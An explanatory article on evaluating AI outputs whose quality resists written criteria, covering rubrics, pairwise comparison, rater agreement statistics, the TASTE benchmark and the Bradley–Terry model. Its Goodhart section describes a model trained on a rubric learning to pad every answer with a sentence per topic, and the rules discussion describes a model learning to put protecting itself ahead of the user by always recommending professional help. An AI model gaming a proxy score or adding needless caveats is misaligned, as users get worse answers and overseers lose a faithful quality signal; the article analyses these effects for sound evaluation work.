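# How to evaluate AI outputs on qualities that resist written criteria

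## What evaluators can and cannot write down

Evaluating an AI system means judging how good its outputs are, usually to choose between two systems or improve one. For some tasks, a mechanical check is enough, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. Much of what people want from a language model (a system that writes text in reply to a request) can't be checked this way. Helpfulness, good judgement and persuasiveness are tacit qualities, which means that competent people recognise them in an answer but cannot fully state them as rules.

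Suppose a woman tells an AI system that she is thinking of leaving a stable job to care for her father. His doctors expect him to live about a year, she has been with her employer for eleven years, and her brother lives nearby but has not offered to help. One answer takes a page to cover savings, the effect of a gap on her career, paid care, her own health, the rest of the family and the value of professional advice, all in terms that would suit anyone in a similar position. The other answer, in four sentences, points out that a year is short enough for her to ask about leave before she resigns, and that she should talk to her brother before doing either, because how much leave she needs depends on what he agrees to do.

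An experienced social worker who reads both answers will probably pick the short one. She is making a pairwise comparison, which means she judges which output is better overall without scoring its parts. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns many such verdicts into one score per output. A second evaluator uses a rubric, a list of criteria whose scores add up to a total. Each criterion is a written statement that an output can meet fully, partly or not at all. If the criteria are the six topics above, the long answer scores six out of six and the short one scores one, for the brother. A third evaluator waits for an outcome measure, something that happened after the woman used the answer, such as clicking a thumbs-up or saying six months later that she was glad of her choice. She may well have clicked the thumbs-up for the long answer because it looks thorough. Whether she is glad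 in six months depends on her father's illness and her employer's reply at least as much as on anything she read.

### Helpfulness, judgement and rules

"Helpfulness" means how well an answer serves the needs of the person who asked, which can differ from what she literally typed. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, describes a version of this. It says the model should attend to what a person immediately wants, the goal behind the request, the standards she would expect without stating them, her right to decide matters in her own life, and her long-term wellbeing. It rejects "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" as a definition. For the woman with the ill father, the goal behind the request is presumably a decent last year with him and a livelihood afterwards, and resigning is one means to that. "Judgement"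 is the ability to see which considerations matter in a particular case and to weigh them against each other.

A developer could avoid much of the trouble of evaluating judgement by training a model to follow rules instead. Askell and colleagues grant that rules have real advantages: outsiders can see them in advance, violations are easier to spot, and users find it harder to talk the model out of them. They keep rules for cases where errors would be very costly, where the model's judgement may not be robust, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Elsewhere they mostly prefer judgement, partly because people who write rules cannot foresee every situation, and a capable model, like a senior professional, can do better than a checklist. Their other reason is how training generalises. A model that learns to always recommend professional help on emotional topics, even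 when this does the person no good, may also learn that it is the kind of system that puts protecting itself ahead of serving the user. A company spokesperson quoted in Fortune (2026) similarly said that models need to apply broad principles "rather than mechanically follow specific rules".

The claim about generalisation is empirical, and Askell and colleagues offer it as their present understanding. They also acknowledge that relying on judgement means a loss of "predictability, transparency, and evaluability". For example, anyone can check whether an answer recommended professional help, but an evaluator has to understand the case to say whether the answer was right to leave the recommendation out.

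### Tacit knowledge and preset criteria

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the modern form to the idea that people can be good at something without being able to explain it. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gives the example of a cyclist, who may not know how she keeps her balance, or may have an entirely wrong theory of it, and still ride perfectly well. He distinguishes attending to a thing from relying on it while attending to something else. The cyclist relies on dozens of small muscular adjustments while she attends to the ride, and if she turned her full attention to the adjustments, she could no longer ride properly. People likewise recognise a face by relying on features they cannot list, and almost any description they give would fit millions of other faces. Medical students learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until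 they have practised applying it at the bedside. Polanyi later wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell", which has become the usual summary of the idea.

Polanyi cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but when asked which syllables those were, they named the wrong ones. Judging legal briefs or career advice is very different from anticipating shocks, but an expert may likewise judge soundly and explain the judgment incorrectly, which should worry anyone who plans to write a rubric by interviewing experts.

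Polanyi thought that some tacit knowledge could be made explicit. Motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and taking a whole apart can deepen a person's understanding of it, as long as she then puts it back together. But a list of parts cannot guarantee that a novice who works through it will reach the expert's verdict. The learner has to discover for herself what the teacher could not put into words.

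In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009), D. Royce Sadler, a researcher on university assessment, compares analytic and holistic grading. In analytic grading, a marker scores each criterion and a formula combines the scores. In holistic grading, the marker judges the work as a whole and then gives reasons. Sadler argues that the two methods would give different grades to many pieces of work even if no marker ever made a mistake.

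Part of his case is that rubrics leave criteria out. Published essay rubrics commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, while a collection he assembled from published lists ran to more than 50 and was still incomplete. Any usable rubric is therefore a sample, and some essays will be good or bad in ways it misses. Under the demanding test he proposes for a set of criteria, nobody should be able to find an outstanding work that fails to excel on all of them, or a mediocre work that is strong on every one.

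Adding up scores lets strength on one criterion offset weakness on another, so an essay that barely addresses the question still earns marks for its presentation. The total also leaves out how criteria interact. Six criteria form 15 pairs and more than 40 larger groups, and any of these combinations might make a work better or worse than its separate scores suggest. Markers notice when the total doesn't match their overall judgment, and Sadler reports that many of them settle on a grade first and then adjust the scores until they add up to it. The student then receives a breakdown that did not produce the grade.

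Sadler drew these observations from conversations with academics and ran no controlled comparison, so they show that the problem occurs but not how often. He also doesn't conclude that holistic grading is better, since holistic markers tire, drift towards leniency or severity, mark an essay lower when it follows a brilliant one, and favour students they like. He excludes work whose quality the criteria fully capture, such as an engineering solution that a marker can test for correctness, efficiency and robustness. He admits that his comparison depends on a "true" grade that nobody can determine independently.

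Many people who work on language models are more hopeful about written criteria. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics in the field, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that evaluators can check independently and reproducibly. They argue that a single overall verdict combines many judgements into one coarse signal, which gives a developer little idea what to fix. That is a fair criticism of pairwise comparison. But their definition also requires the criteria to be independent of one another, and Sadler says markers find that criteria which looked separate on paper blur together once marking starts.

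How much of quality people can write down is partly an empirical question. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) gathered 2.8 million texts from seven fields and 317 million judgements that people had already made of them, such as upvotes, prizes and an academic conference's acceptance decisions. They then tried to predict which texts people had rewarded, using three sets of models. The first used only checks that a program can run, the second added criteria scored by a language model, and the third learned directly from the texts and the judgements. Written criteria captured at least 85% of the preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Because their search might have missed good criteria, they also estimated how much undiscovered ones could add.

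The remainder is what the best available criteria fail to predict, and Spangher and colleagues do not claim that it is proven tacit knowledge. People rather than AI systems wrote most of the texts, and a text that wins votes may not be good. Still, the result partly supports both camps, because in every field the criteria explain most but not all of the votes.

### Three reasons why criteria fall short

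A shortfall of this kind can have different causes, and the causes call for different remedies.

Experts sometimes cannot put into words what they see. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how lawyers grade legal work, counts strategic judgement and persuasive force among the features that are hard to list in advance. A senior litigator may be sure that one brief will persuade a judge and that another, with the same authorities in the same order, will not, yet be unable to explain the difference. Spending more time on the rubric will not help her much, but she can choose between the two briefs, and her choices can serve as examples for others.

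In other cases the experts can name every criterion, but the right weights change from one request to the next. For example, one answer to the question about leaving work may be strong on money and weak on family, and another the reverse. If a rubric gives money the weight *m* and family the weight *f*, then *m* must exceed *f* for someone with no savings, but *f* must exceed *m* for someone with a secure pension whose father has weeks to live, so no fixed pair of weights ranks the answers correctly for both people. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, make the related complaint that a weighted sum leaves out how the parts of a story affect each other, since a character's psychology shapes the logic of the plot and the plot constrains the tone. An evaluator can write a new rubric for each request, but this takes a lot of expert time. She can instead add a criterion such as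 "gives most space to what matters most for this person", but applying it requires the judgement that the rubric was supposed to replace.

Evaluators also sometimes discover the relevant criteria only after reading some outputs. In the user study in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), two software practitioners at first failed any output in which a model had picked out something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Sadler points out that university markers who discover a new criterion halfway through can't add it without breaking their promise to students that the published list is final. People evaluating AI outputs have made no such promise, so they can revise the list as long as they rescore the outputs they have already marked.

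### Agreement and accuracy

Whichever method evaluators choose, they need to know whether its results are reliable and valid. Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgements of the same outputs agree. Validity is how far a measure tracks the quality it is meant to track. Low reliability undermines validity, since judges who contradict one another cannot all be tracking the same thing. But reliable judgements can still be invalid. For example, if three hurried raters each pick the longer answer in a hundred pairs, they will agree every time but will have measured length instead of the intended quality.

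In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) audited their own pilot test at the company Chance AI, in which three experts had judged 250 pairs of designs, such as book covers and brand identities. The experts agreed perfectly in three of the four domains. But the preferred item came first in 95.6% of all pairs, so a program that always chose the first item would score 0.956, and one that looked only for a telltale word in the file names would score 0.912. The fault was in how the team had built the pairs, and nothing suggests that the experts judged badly. But the team could not tell from the experts' agreement that a high score on the test might have nothing to do with taste. Even after the team shuffled the positions, all five models they tested got every pair right in the three domains where the experts had been unanimous, so those pairs were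 too easy to tell one model from another.

Reliability is also much easier to report than validity, because an evaluator can compute it from the verdicts alone. Validity requires a standard outside the verdicts, and for tacit qualities that standard is usually missing. Yang and colleagues observe that a rubric and a set of comparisons each amount to a definition of quality, and neither can serve as a neutral test of the other.

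### What happens when a measure becomes a goal

All three kinds of evidence are proxies, measurable stand-ins for a quality nobody can measure directly. Goodhart's law holds that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise for it.

The mildest form of this is statistical. A proxy score can be written as *P* = *Q* + *E*, where *Q* is true quality and *E* is everything else that moves the score. If *Q* and *E* are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, then on average only half of a high-scoring answer's lead in *P* comes from quality. Choosing by *P* still beats choosing at random, but the average gain in quality is smaller than the gain in score.

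The problem gets worse when whoever produces the answers can raise *E* directly. For example, when people don't know that anyone is counting the relevant topics in their answers, a higher count probably does reflect more thought. But if a developer trains a model to increase the count, the easiest way to do so is to include a sentence on every topic for every user. Training then removes replies like the four-sentence one about leave and the brother, which was the better answer.

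Spangher and colleagues found something similar without anyone gaming a score. The more weight they gave to written criteria in their models of what people prefer, the less the models captured of the preferences those criteria did not cover. The reverse did not happen. They call this an analogy to Goodhart's law, which seems as strong a claim as their evidence supports, since they changed the weighting in a predictive model and did not train a system to optimize for the criteria.

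## Choosing raters and making their judgements agree

The social worker preferred the four-sentence answer. The woman who asked the question could also have judged it, as could a paid rater with a page of instructions and no background in care or employment, and each of the three would notice different things.

### Users, experts and trained raters

As the user, the woman knows how she and her brother get on and how long her savings would last, so she can tell whether an answer fits her situation. But she asked because she didn't know what to do, which makes her a poor judge of whether the answer left out an option or misdescribed her right to take leave.

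An expert can spot those faults but has to guess at the user's circumstances. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate AI replies to invented messages about mental health. One psychiatrist said afterwards that the risk of a reply depends on how isolated the user is, whom they might consult and what they will do next, and that raters know none of this.

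Experts also disagree with one another. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 AI-written comments on program code into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise, and each pair agreed on between 48% and 75% of the comments. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, describes the agreement among JudgmentBench's rubric raters as only moderate.

Trained raters cost less, and a developer can hire enough of them to judge thousands of outputs, but they mainly notice what their instructions tell them to look for. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), two annotators applied criteria that drew on the relevant communities' knowledge. Their agreement score was 0.88 for pictures of Braille notetakers but 0.64 for pictures of guide canes. Slightly rewording the criteria, for example to say "at least one section",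 would have settled some of their disagreements, but judging whether a cane's pattern was "too decorative" takes someone who knows what canes normally look like.

Evaluators should ask users whether an answer met their needs and experts whether it was sound. Trained raters suit qualities that instructions can define precisely.

### Writing the brief

A good brief makes clear what question raters are answering without hinting at the verdict. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, wrote one for ten researchers judging proposals for AI safety research, which is work on preventing harm from AI systems. The researchers were to imagine themselves as mentors choosing projects for a fellowship with two fellows, four months and a fixed computing budget. They were to overlook faults that are easy to fix, such as the choice of dataset. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 on a scale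 tied to familiar levels of work, with 1 for a typical language-model idea and 5 for the idea of an experienced full-time researcher. They could call two proposals roughly equal, and skip questions outside their expertise.

Almost none of this favours one kind of proposal over another. The exception is a worked example, a write-up of a well-known paper that the brief said would have deserved a 5 when it was new. Examples make a scale concrete, but they may lead raters to favour proposals that resemble them. Using several dissimilar examples would reduce that risk.

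A longer brief helps only if raters follow it. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), human annotators and language models labelled conversations for harmful intent. In the category of non-violent crime, three humans did not all agree on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three models that had read the same detailed definitions. The humans disagreed partly because they filed each conversation under a single category instead of considering every category separately. A practice round on a few cases with known answers would probably have exposed this mistake.

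### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of outputs or pairs on which two raters give the same verdict. It flatters raters who have few options, because two people who toss coins to choose between two answers will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ)

Here *A*ₒ is the observed agreement and *A*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. If each rater picks the first answer in half of the pairs, chance agreement is 50%, and 70% observed agreement gives a kappa of (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

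Real preference data is often close to that figure. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. They agreed on 71.4% of comparisons, and a version of kappa for several raters was 0.43. It was 0.50 for reports on law and regulation and 0.35 for those on the arts. Researchers usually call values in the 0.40s moderate, while *Cross-lingual Opinions and Emotions Mining in Comparable Documents* (2025) counts only values above 0.8 as good. These labels are conventions, and a kappa high enough to compare two systems over a thousand pairs may be far too low for a decision about a single output.

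The same raw agreement can give different kappas, because kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Two annotators in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) agreed on 68% of items when choosing among five levels, which gave a kappa of 0.54. On balanced pairs, where chance agreement is 50%, 68% would give 0.36.

Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if most of their verdicts are the same. In *FFE-Hallu* (2026), two Persian speakers checked whether models had used real idioms. They agreed on 94.0% of one model's outputs with a kappa of 0.58, and on 91.5% of another's with a kappa of 0.84. The first model's figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 86% agreement, because most of its outputs fell into the same category. In *I play of the cello* (2026), every sentence pair in one sample favoured the same side, so kappa was 0 despite high raw agreement.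 A sample with no variety can't show whether raters can tell good from bad, so that zero isn't evidence that they were careless.

Raw agreement and kappa are therefore worth reporting together, along with the share of verdicts in each category and the number of raters and items. The figures should describe the verdicts before anyone reconciled them, as in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, since raters who have settled their differences will agree. When raters give scores, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between outputs. Jafari and colleagues cite a review that found that most of the major papers on training models from human feedback reported no agreement statistics.

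### From agreement to accuracy

Under strong assumptions, the rate at which raters agree also shows how often they are right. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, that two raters each pick it with probability *p*, and that they err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If they agree on 68% of pairs, *p* is 0.8, because 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A majority of three such raters is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896), and a majority of five about 94%. A small panel can therefore give dependable verdicts even if any two of its members disagree on about a third of the pairs.

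The equation has a second solution, *p* = 0.2. Raters who are wrong 80% of the time also agree on 68% of pairs, so only evidence from outside the panel can rule this out.

The assumption of independent errors is more likely to fail. If every rater makes the same mistake on one pair in ten, perhaps because the worse answer is longer and looks more thorough, and they err independently on the rest, then the same 68% agreement implies that each rater is right only about 69% of the time. A majority of three is right 78% of the time, and a majority of five 82%. No panel can pass 90%, because extra raters repeat the shared mistake.

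*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell whether raters who agree are also correct. Two human raters labelled 90 cases with a kappa of only 0.17, while two leading models from different companies reached 0.60 with each other. The models agreed only weakly with either human, and the humans agreed too little with each other to provide a standard for checking whether the models' shared judgements were right.

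A model can agree with an expert more often than experts agree with each other, although people tend to treat human agreement as a ceiling for models. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* calls its 71.4% agreement rate between experts a practical upper bound for any model trained on its labels, which is too pessimistic. If the experts' errors are independent, that rate means each expert is right about 83% of the time, so a model that always picked the better report would match a single expert on about 83% of pairs.

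Evaluators can vary the number of raters per pair. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that people agreed more on prompts where AI ratings clearly separated the two responses, and it suggests assigning more human raters to the other prompts.

### TASTE

The worth of a research proposal is a tacit quality that nobody can check before someone carries the proposal out. Baig and colleagues therefore used the preferences of experienced researchers as the standard and asked how well language models could predict them.

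They started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, worked out questions that might have prompted each one and wrote new proposals in response. After several rounds of selection, 135 proposals remained, three for each of 45 questions. The ten judges had six months to four years of experience in AI safety and came from MATS (a research fellowship) and Constellation (a research centre).

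Four researchers independently judged each set of three proposals and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements, and each revised their own scores. To measure agreement, the team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. This sensibly prevented partners who had persuaded each other from inflating the result.

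Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time on the preferences they held with strong confidence.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Next the team turned the scores into a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for models. They kept pairs of proposals that one researcher, strongly confident after discussion, had scored at least two points apart, and they used no proposal more than ten times. This left 92 pairs. Most pairs compared proposals for different questions, so often no other researcher had scored both. The team therefore drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher, and checked which proposal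 scored higher. These simulated preferences matched the first researcher's 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

The models did much worse. Anthropic's Fable 5 came first of 19 at 60%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 59% and xAI's Grok 4.5 at 58%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so only Fable 5 was above chance, and only narrowly. If all 19 models had been guessing independently, the best of them would have had a roughly even chance of reaching 60%. Fable 5's result is a little more convincing than this because its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and rose similarly when it scored proposals one at a time.

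Most models did better when shown the researchers' brief. Fable 5, for example, rose from 46% to 60%. Adding examples of the researchers' past judgements had mixed effects. With both the brief and the examples, Kimi K3 rose to 66%, which would have put it first, while Opus 5 fell to 41%. Baig and colleagues found crude rules in the models' explanations about which techniques a given researcher liked, so they left the examples out of the main test.

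Swapping the order of the two proposals also shifted the most sensitive model's stated probability by 25 percentage points on average. Models that shifted more tended to score lower, even though the team averaged over both orders. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions in the brief to ignore this. On the 18 pairs that shared a question, hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points.

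### How much the TASTE figures can bear

The rise from 53% to 68% reflects filtering as well as any effect of discussion. Over all preferences, agreement fell slightly after discussion, from 53% to 49%. Among strongly confident preferences it rose from 59% to 68%, but by then only 58 of the 328 comparisons remained. That rise is about as large as the sampling error on the difference, so chance could easily account for it. Two results favour discussion. Agreement did not improve when the partners' earlier scores were simply averaged, and it was higher after filtering and discussion for all seven researchers who still had strongly confident preferences, though for two of them this rests on two or three comparisons.

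Filtering by confidence and score gap raises agreement largely by discarding hard cases. This is legitimate in a test, which needs questions with defensible answers, and the team did not pick pairs because other researchers agreed with the label. But the 77% is for proposals that someone thought were clearly unequal, so it is weak evidence of how often researchers would agree on the close comparisons that take up most of a selection meeting. The team also checked its filters on the same data used to build the benchmark, so a fresh sample might show less agreement. When the team collected 24 further sets, with four of the researchers and a somewhat different way of generating proposals, agreement was much lower.

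Most of the labels also come from two researchers, who supplied 38 and 27 of the 92, so a model's score depends heavily on how closely its judgements match their tastes. Four proposals appear ten times each. On the 52 pairs without them, human agreement drops to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, so the gap between them shrinks from 17 points to 8.

Even strong agreement between raters might reflect fashion in the field. Researchers from two neighbouring programmes read many of the same papers and may share an enthusiasm for a technique that turns out not to work. Neither discussion nor comparing their labels can reveal this, because they share the same errors. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may not represent the field and sometimes rated proposals outside their specialties. They recommend that future studies keep raters to narrower areas.

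Readers of the paper also objected that the researchers could talk before settling on their scores and the models could not. The team conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another objection was that both sides had too little to work with. The researchers had about six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it, and the models used few tokens and could not search the web. A third reader worried that developers would train models on such a benchmark and improve their research judgement in general, not just in safety. The team replied that it is unclear how far such gains carry over between fields.

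These objections weaken the claim that models lag behind human experts in research taste. They do less to weaken the more useful finding that experienced people hardly agree when they judge such proposals quickly and alone. That finding should worry anyone who treats a single expert's verdict on each output as the truth.

### Disagreement as error and as difference

Raising agreement among raters is worthwhile only if their disagreement was a mistake. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes error, where a rater did not follow the instructions, from ambiguity, where the instructions did not settle the answer, and subjectivity, where the answer depends on the rater's values or beliefs. It recommends feedback or retraining for error, and better instructions for ambiguity and subjectivity. But better instructions can produce agreement on subjective questions only if whoever writes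 them decides whose values count.

Baig and colleagues had a model sort 129 disagreements from the TASTE discussions by cause, so the shares are rough. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one did not know of earlier work. A second reading or a list of references could remove most of these. In 23% the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. Those disputes have a right answer that nobody knows yet, so it makes sense to ask raters for probabilities and record what result would settle the question. In another 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and more facts might not have led them to agree.

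The most direct test for error is to show a rater the same output twice, though few studies do this. A rater who contradicts herself is probably not expressing a considered difference in values. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research in which pathologists who saw the same borderline biopsy twice gave the same reading only 53% of the time. An evaluator can repeat a tenth of the items, report how often raters agree with themselves, and use majority verdicts where the inconsistency looks random.

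Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether AI answers to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases overall, and on 28.0% of those where the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased. When the medicine was unsettled, they disagreed on 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. Presumably physicians who don't know a patient's age or medication imagine different patients, and so disagree about what the patient needs. The remedy is to supply the missing details, or to ask for a separate verdict for each kind of patient, and to report agreement before and after. This won't remove most disagreement, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation. Most cases had just two raters and no physician judged a case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell how much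 of the remaining disagreement came from individual physicians being inconsistent.

The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues are the clearest case of raters differing in values. They rated 360 replies on eight qualities after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. The intraclass correlations still ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They agreed least on how clearly a reply stated the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5, including 163 (96%) of the 170 replies that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews, she explained that she gave high marks only when a reply said outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. Her colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

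Averaging one psychiatrist's 2 with another's 4 gives a 3, which represents neither view. Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve such disputes. Their study had only three raters, so it shows that these disputes can happen but not how often. Adding a sentence to the rubric saying whether a reply must identify itself as AI would probably have raised agreement a good deal, but only by adopting one psychiatrist's standard without showing that it was the right one. Pairwise comparison would mostly have hidden the dispute, because a rater who gives nearly every reply a 2 has little reason to prefer one reply to another on this point.

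Asking raters to mark their evidence can help distinguish misreading from a difference in standards. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that annotators had labelled as hateful or merely offensive, along with the words they had highlighted as reasons for their choice. Most pairs of annotators who chose different labels had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. They had apparently read the post the same way but had different thresholds for calling it hateful, and a majority label would discard the minority's threshold.

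For disagreements of this kind, evaluators should publish how the raters split and, where they can, the reasons. Borgohain and Mariathas point out that keeping every verdict lets readers distinguish a model that got a case wrong from one that sided with the minority of physicians. Suppose three of five raters prefer the short answer about leaving work, and the other two object that an AI system should always recommend professional advice for such a decision. A developer who sees only "short answer preferred" will not know that the raters disagreed about whether to require that recommendation, which is a policy question someone has to decide.

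## Ranking outputs by comparing them in pairs

When the social worker picks the four-sentence answer, she only has to decide that it is better than the other one, not how good it is. Many researchers believe that people compare two things more reliably than they rate one on a scale. Similarly, someone holding two parcels can usually tell which is heavier, even if her guess at either weight would be far off.

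Researchers usually credit two psychologists, Louis Thurstone and Donald Laming, with the idea that people compare better than they rate. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) found that people who use comparisons to grade schoolwork rarely cite any evidence for it beyond their work. Laming also thought that people do neither very well. He wrote that when a comparison has no objective basis, people have no defence against suggestions from others.

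Thurstone's own contribution was a way to turn comparisons into measurements. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, first published in 1927, supposes that a sample of handwriting seems slightly better or worse each time a person looks at it. If one sample is far better than another, it will seem better almost every time, and if the two are close, the verdicts will split. The split therefore shows how far apart the samples are. In the simplest version of the law,

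*S*₁ − *S*₂ = 1.41*x*

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the two qualities and *x* is the point on a standard bell curve that matches the share of verdicts for the first sample. The unit is the amount by which one sample's apparent quality varies. If 70% of verdicts favour the first sample, *x* is 0.52 and the samples are 0.74 units apart.

This version assumes that every sample varies equally and independently, and Thurstone recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling". He also warned against applying the law to a group of judges split by prejudices for or against particular features. Kelly and colleagues add that he worked with things people can take in almost at a glance. Someone comparing two long reports must remember the first while reading the second, and may end up judging each against a standard in her head.

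Comparing outputs in pairs can work even when some raters are stricter than others. A harsh rater will give the same two answers lower marks than a lenient one, but they can still agree on which answer is better.

### Running a comparison

Suppose a developer has three versions of an AI system, A, B and C, and wants to know which gives the best advice to people facing decisions like the woman's. The developer starts with a random sample of requests from users, because a version that does well on invented requests may do badly on real ones. Each version answers every request, and raters then see two answers to the same request.

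The raters should not know which version wrote which answer, so she removes names, file names and anything else that identifies the source. She also randomises which answer comes first. Without this step, a test can go badly wrong, as in the pilot test that Wu and colleagues audited, where the better design was nearly always first.

The evaluator has to decide in advance what to do about ties. Thurstone allowed none. Forcing raters to choose picks up slight preferences, but they choose at random when they can't tell the answers apart. If she allows ties, she can count a tie as half a win for each side. Her choice can change the win rate substantially. A version that wins 30 comparisons, ties 40 and loses 30 has a win rate of 30% if ties count as zero wins, 50% if they count as half, and 70% if she reports how often it was "at least as good".

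She then collects the verdicts, records who judged what, and fits a score to each version. The number of verdicts she needs depends on how close the versions are. When two versions are nearly equal, about 400 independent comparisons estimate the win rate to within 5 percentage points, and about 100 estimate it to within 10.

### The Bradley–Terry model

If the developer compares every pair of versions equally often, they can rank the versions by number of wins. Otherwise, a version may look good because it was mostly compared with weak ones. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, corrects for this.

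The model assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1. Odds behave this way if each version *i* has a strength π*ᵢ*, a positive number, and the odds that *i* beats *j* are π*ᵢ*/π*ⱼ*. Writing the score *sᵢ* for the natural logarithm of π*ᵢ* gives

P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*))

Only the difference between two scores affects the probability, so the developer can set any one score to 0. Thurstone's simplest version has the same structure but uses a bell curve instead of this formula. The two usually give very similar results.

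To fit the model, she looks for the scores that make the verdicts she collected most probable. Let *wᵢⱼ* be the number of times *i* beat *j*, and *nᵢⱼ* the number of times they met. The logarithm of the probability of all the verdicts is the sum of *wᵢⱼ* ln P(*i* beats *j*) over every winner and loser. It reaches its maximum when, for every version *i*,

Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢⱼ* = Σ*ⱼ* *nᵢⱼ* P(*i* beats *j*)

In other words, the number of wins the model predicts for each version must equal the number it actually had.

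Suppose we compare each pair of versions 20 times. A beats B 14 to 6, B beats C 13 to 7, and A beats C 16 to 4, so A has 30 wins, B has 19 and C has 11. With B's score fixed at 0, the scores that reproduce these totals are about 0.82 for A and −0.60 for C.

| Pair | Verdicts | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 14 to 6 | 70% | 69.5% |
| B against C | 13 to 7 | 65% | 64.5% |
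| A against C | 16 to 4 | 80% | 80.5% |

As a check, A's predicted wins are 20 × (0.695 + 0.805) = 30. The fit is close because multiplying A's odds against B by B's odds against C nearly gives A's observed odds against C. The product is (14/6) × (13/7), or about 4.3 to 1, and the observed odds are 4 to 1.

The scores are less precise than they look, and a leaderboard that showed only the order A, B, C would hide this. The 95% interval for A's lead over B runs from about 0.03 to 1.61, which corresponds to a win rate between 51% and 83%. The interval for B's lead over C runs from −0.18 to 1.37, so C may be better than B. Only A's lead over C is secure, with a win rate between 64% and 91%.

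Even these intervals assume that the 60 verdicts are independent. If the verdicts come from only ten requests, and A happens to suit two of them very well, the intervals are too narrow. The developer can allow for this by drawing ten requests at random from her ten, with repeats allowed, refitting the scores, and doing this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is a more realistic interval. If a few raters supplied most of the verdicts, she should resample raters as well.

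### Preferences that form a cycle

Now suppose C had beaten A 16 to 4 and the other results had stayed the same. A would beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A. No set of scores can reproduce this, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must also score higher than C.

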